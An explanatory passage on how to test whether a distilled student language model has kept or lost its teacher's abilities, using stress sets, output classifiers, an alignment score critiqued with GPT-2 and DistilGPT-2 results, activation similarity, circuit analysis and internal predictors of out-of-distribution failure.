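The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent samples of the relevant prompts that users will send. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent prompts. The calculation also doesn't apply when someone searches for a wording that makes the student fail, as the renaming attacks on code models did.

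A stress set can reveal only the losses someone thought to test for. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out, for example, that compression can change a model's social biases without affecting standard scores. A developer who had not thought about bias would have no stress set for it.

One can look for unexpected differences by training a classifier to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) does this, and also uses judges that try to pick out the teacher's answer from a pair. Distillation raised the average similarity between the student's and teacher's answers from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama student. According to the paper, such a rise doesn't make the two models indistinguishable. A classifier can detect a difference only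 if the test prompts bring it out, so it could still miss a rare loss.

### The alignment score

Output tests can't show how the student reaches its answers. Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score, computed automatically in three steps, that compares the student's internal computation on a task with the teacher's.

1. Ablate each head and MLP in turn and record how much the logit difference falls. Divide each fall by the largest one in the same model. The result is the component's influence, from 0 to 1, and a component whose removal helps gets 0.
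2. Pair each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type. For heads, similarity is the cosine between their average activations. For MLPs, it compares the three main directions in which their activations vary. Several teacher components can share one partner.
3. Combine these numbers:

alignment = average over pairs of similarity × (1 − |teacher's influence − student's influence|)

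A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Haskins and Adams list the alignment for each task beside the average of the two models' logit differences and the gap between them. Adding half the gap to the average gives the teacher's logit difference, and subtracting it gives the student's. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, the results are:

| Task | Alignment | Average | Gap | Teacher | Student |
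|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences in digits | 0.945 | 5.02 | 2.20 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| Number sequences in words | 0.940 | 1.09 | 5.53 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| Indirect object identification (names) | 0.918 | 1.31 | 3.70 | 3.16 | −0.54 |

On two of the three tasks, the student ranks the wrong answer above the right one, yet its alignment score stays above 0.9. The scores for digits and words are almost identical, although the student can do only one of these tasks.

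The formula allows this because it counts every pair equally, whether or not the component matters for the task, although Haskins and Adams describe the score as influence-weighted. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. Suppose that 146 of them have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95 to their partners, while the ten that do the task have no counterpart and contribute zero. The score is then 146 × 0.95 / 156 = 0.89. If the student had kept those ten as well as the others, the score would be 0.95.

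The influence scale also doesn't measure how much a component contributes in absolute terms. The most influential component in each model gets 1, whether removing it causes a drop of 2 logits or 0.02, so a student that barely responds to the task can have the same pattern of influence as a teacher that does it well.

Averaging a head's activations over the dataset removes much of what matters in the name task, because the right name changes from prompt to prompt and most of what the head adds about any particular name cancels out. Two heads can therefore have similar averages even if only one of them finds the right name. The layers that DistilGPT-2 seems to have inherited from GPT-2 could also raise the similarity score.

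To validate the alignment score, Haskins and Adams added increasing amounts of random noise to the student's activations. The score fell and levelled off at about 0.2. This shows that the score detects damage spread throughout a model, but not that it detects the loss of one ability. GPT-2 and DistilBERT still scored 0.77 on digit sequences, even though they are not teacher and student and process text differently.

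The exact score also depends on the set-up. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.945 on digit sequences with 384 examples, but 0.865 in a separate analysis with 100. That drop is three times as large as the difference between their scores on digit sequences and the name task. Other ways of scaling influence and matching components gave scores from 0.81 to 0.95, but the three teacher–student pairs always ranked in the same order.

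Haskins and Adams recommend the score mainly for choosing between students that perform about equally well. In that use, any student that fails the task would already have been ruled out. They didn't test whether a higher score among equally capable students predicts better performance on new inputs. Weighting each pair by the teacher component's influence would be an obvious improvement, and it would lower the score to zero in the example with 156 components.

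### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on a stress set | How often the student fails on that kind of input | Losses nobody tested for, and skills the student doesn't show |
| Ablation and patching | Which components the behaviour depends on for those prompts | Other components that could do the same job, and other prompts |
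| Activation similarity | Whether two models represent a set of inputs in similar ways | Whether the student uses that information |
| Further training | Whether the weights give the student a head start on a hidden skill | Remains of a skill that don't speed up relearning |

High activation similarity is weak evidence that a student kept an ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found an average CKA of 0.921 between corresponding layers of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, although the student had lost the ability to do the name task. They measured similarity on simple children's stories, so the layers may be less alike on the prompts where the student fails.

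CKA can also be high by accident. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can indicate similarity that isn't there, depending on the number of features per input. With the usual formula, two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 768 numbers per prompt, would have a CKA of about 0.88 on 100 prompts and 0.43 on 1,000. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a version that corrects for this. Similarity can mislead in other ways too. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that image classifiers' activations were more alike on images where their predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed.

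Ablation gives better evidence because it tests whether the output depends on a component, but the circuit it finds is not unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, so a student that lacks the teacher's circuit may do the task another way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit a search finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that GPT-2's circuit for names fails on some harmless variations of the task.

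*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that many circuits reproduced a model's correct answers much more reliably than its specific wrong answers, and it recommends testing both. A circuit meant to explain why DistilGPT-2 ranks the wrong name higher would have to reproduce those wrong answers.

### Do internal measures predict behaviour on new inputs?

The main reason to examine a student's internals is to anticipate failures that no stress set covers. Recent work on single models suggests that internal measures can help.

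In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Median accuracy on sums such as "44 + 22" was 87% when they were written in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish words and 7% in Italian words.

The researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for sums written in digits. They then measured how much each model relied on the same neurons for sums written in words. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the result for Italian was not statistically significant. Within a single model, answers that relied more on these neurons were also more likely to be right.

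The measure predicted failure better than success. When a model hardly used its digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use the circuit, the answer was more likely to be right but could still be wrong for other reasons.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities predicted whether answers were right at least as well as use of the digit circuit did, and it is a much simpler measure. Entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English and 20.4% for Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for circuit use. The circuit measure still added information that entropy didn't provide, but entropy is the better one to try first when the probabilities are available.

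Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a more direct causal test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One of their five tasks is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers locate the activations that carry the key intermediate result, copy them from a new prompt into prompts that the model answers correctly, and check whether the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new prompt. If it does, they predict that this answer is right.

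They tested this on altered prompts, for example with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The best version of their method improved the average AUC-ROC across the tasks by 13.84% over earlier methods. The method requires someone to have already mapped how the model does the task, which has rarely been done for the behaviours a developer worries about.

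Some internal measures are not useful in this way. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined geometric properties of models' output matrices and last-layer activations, such as how many directions they use. Loss on familiar text predicted performance on unfamiliar text better than these properties did.

None of these studies compares students with their teachers. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 would be a good first pair to compare, since only GPT-2 can continue number sequences written as words. If the result for sums carries over, GPT-2 should use much the same components for digits and words, and DistilGPT-2 should not. A stronger test would be to take several students with equal average scores and use their circuits to predict which ones will fail on a new format before running the prompts.

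### Which test to use first

A developer can show that a student is good enough for a particular use by testing it on stress sets for the behaviours that matter in that use. Showing that the student's internal computation resembles the teacher's adds little. To show that the student behaves like its teacher, the developer should run both models on the same stress sets, compare their probabilities if possible, and then train a classifier to look for differences that nobody thought to test for.

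To test whether a student works the same way as its teacher, researchers should first compare the models' outputs, because this is easy and a mismatch can rule this out. If the outputs agree, the next step is to ablate and patch components in both models. Researchers can use activation similarity to choose which components to test, but not to decide whether the models work the same way. To attribute a match to distillation, they also need to compare the student with a model that started from the student's initial weights but trained without the teacher.

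Good behaviour on a stress set is necessary but not enough to show that the student no longer has a dangerous skill. The student should also go through a relearning test like the one for Korean, alongside a model that never had the skill.

For now, internal measures are most useful as warnings. If the teacher relies on a circuit for an important behaviour and the student seems to lack that circuit, the developer should test that behaviour in the student with more stress prompts, including ones with unusual wordings and formats.
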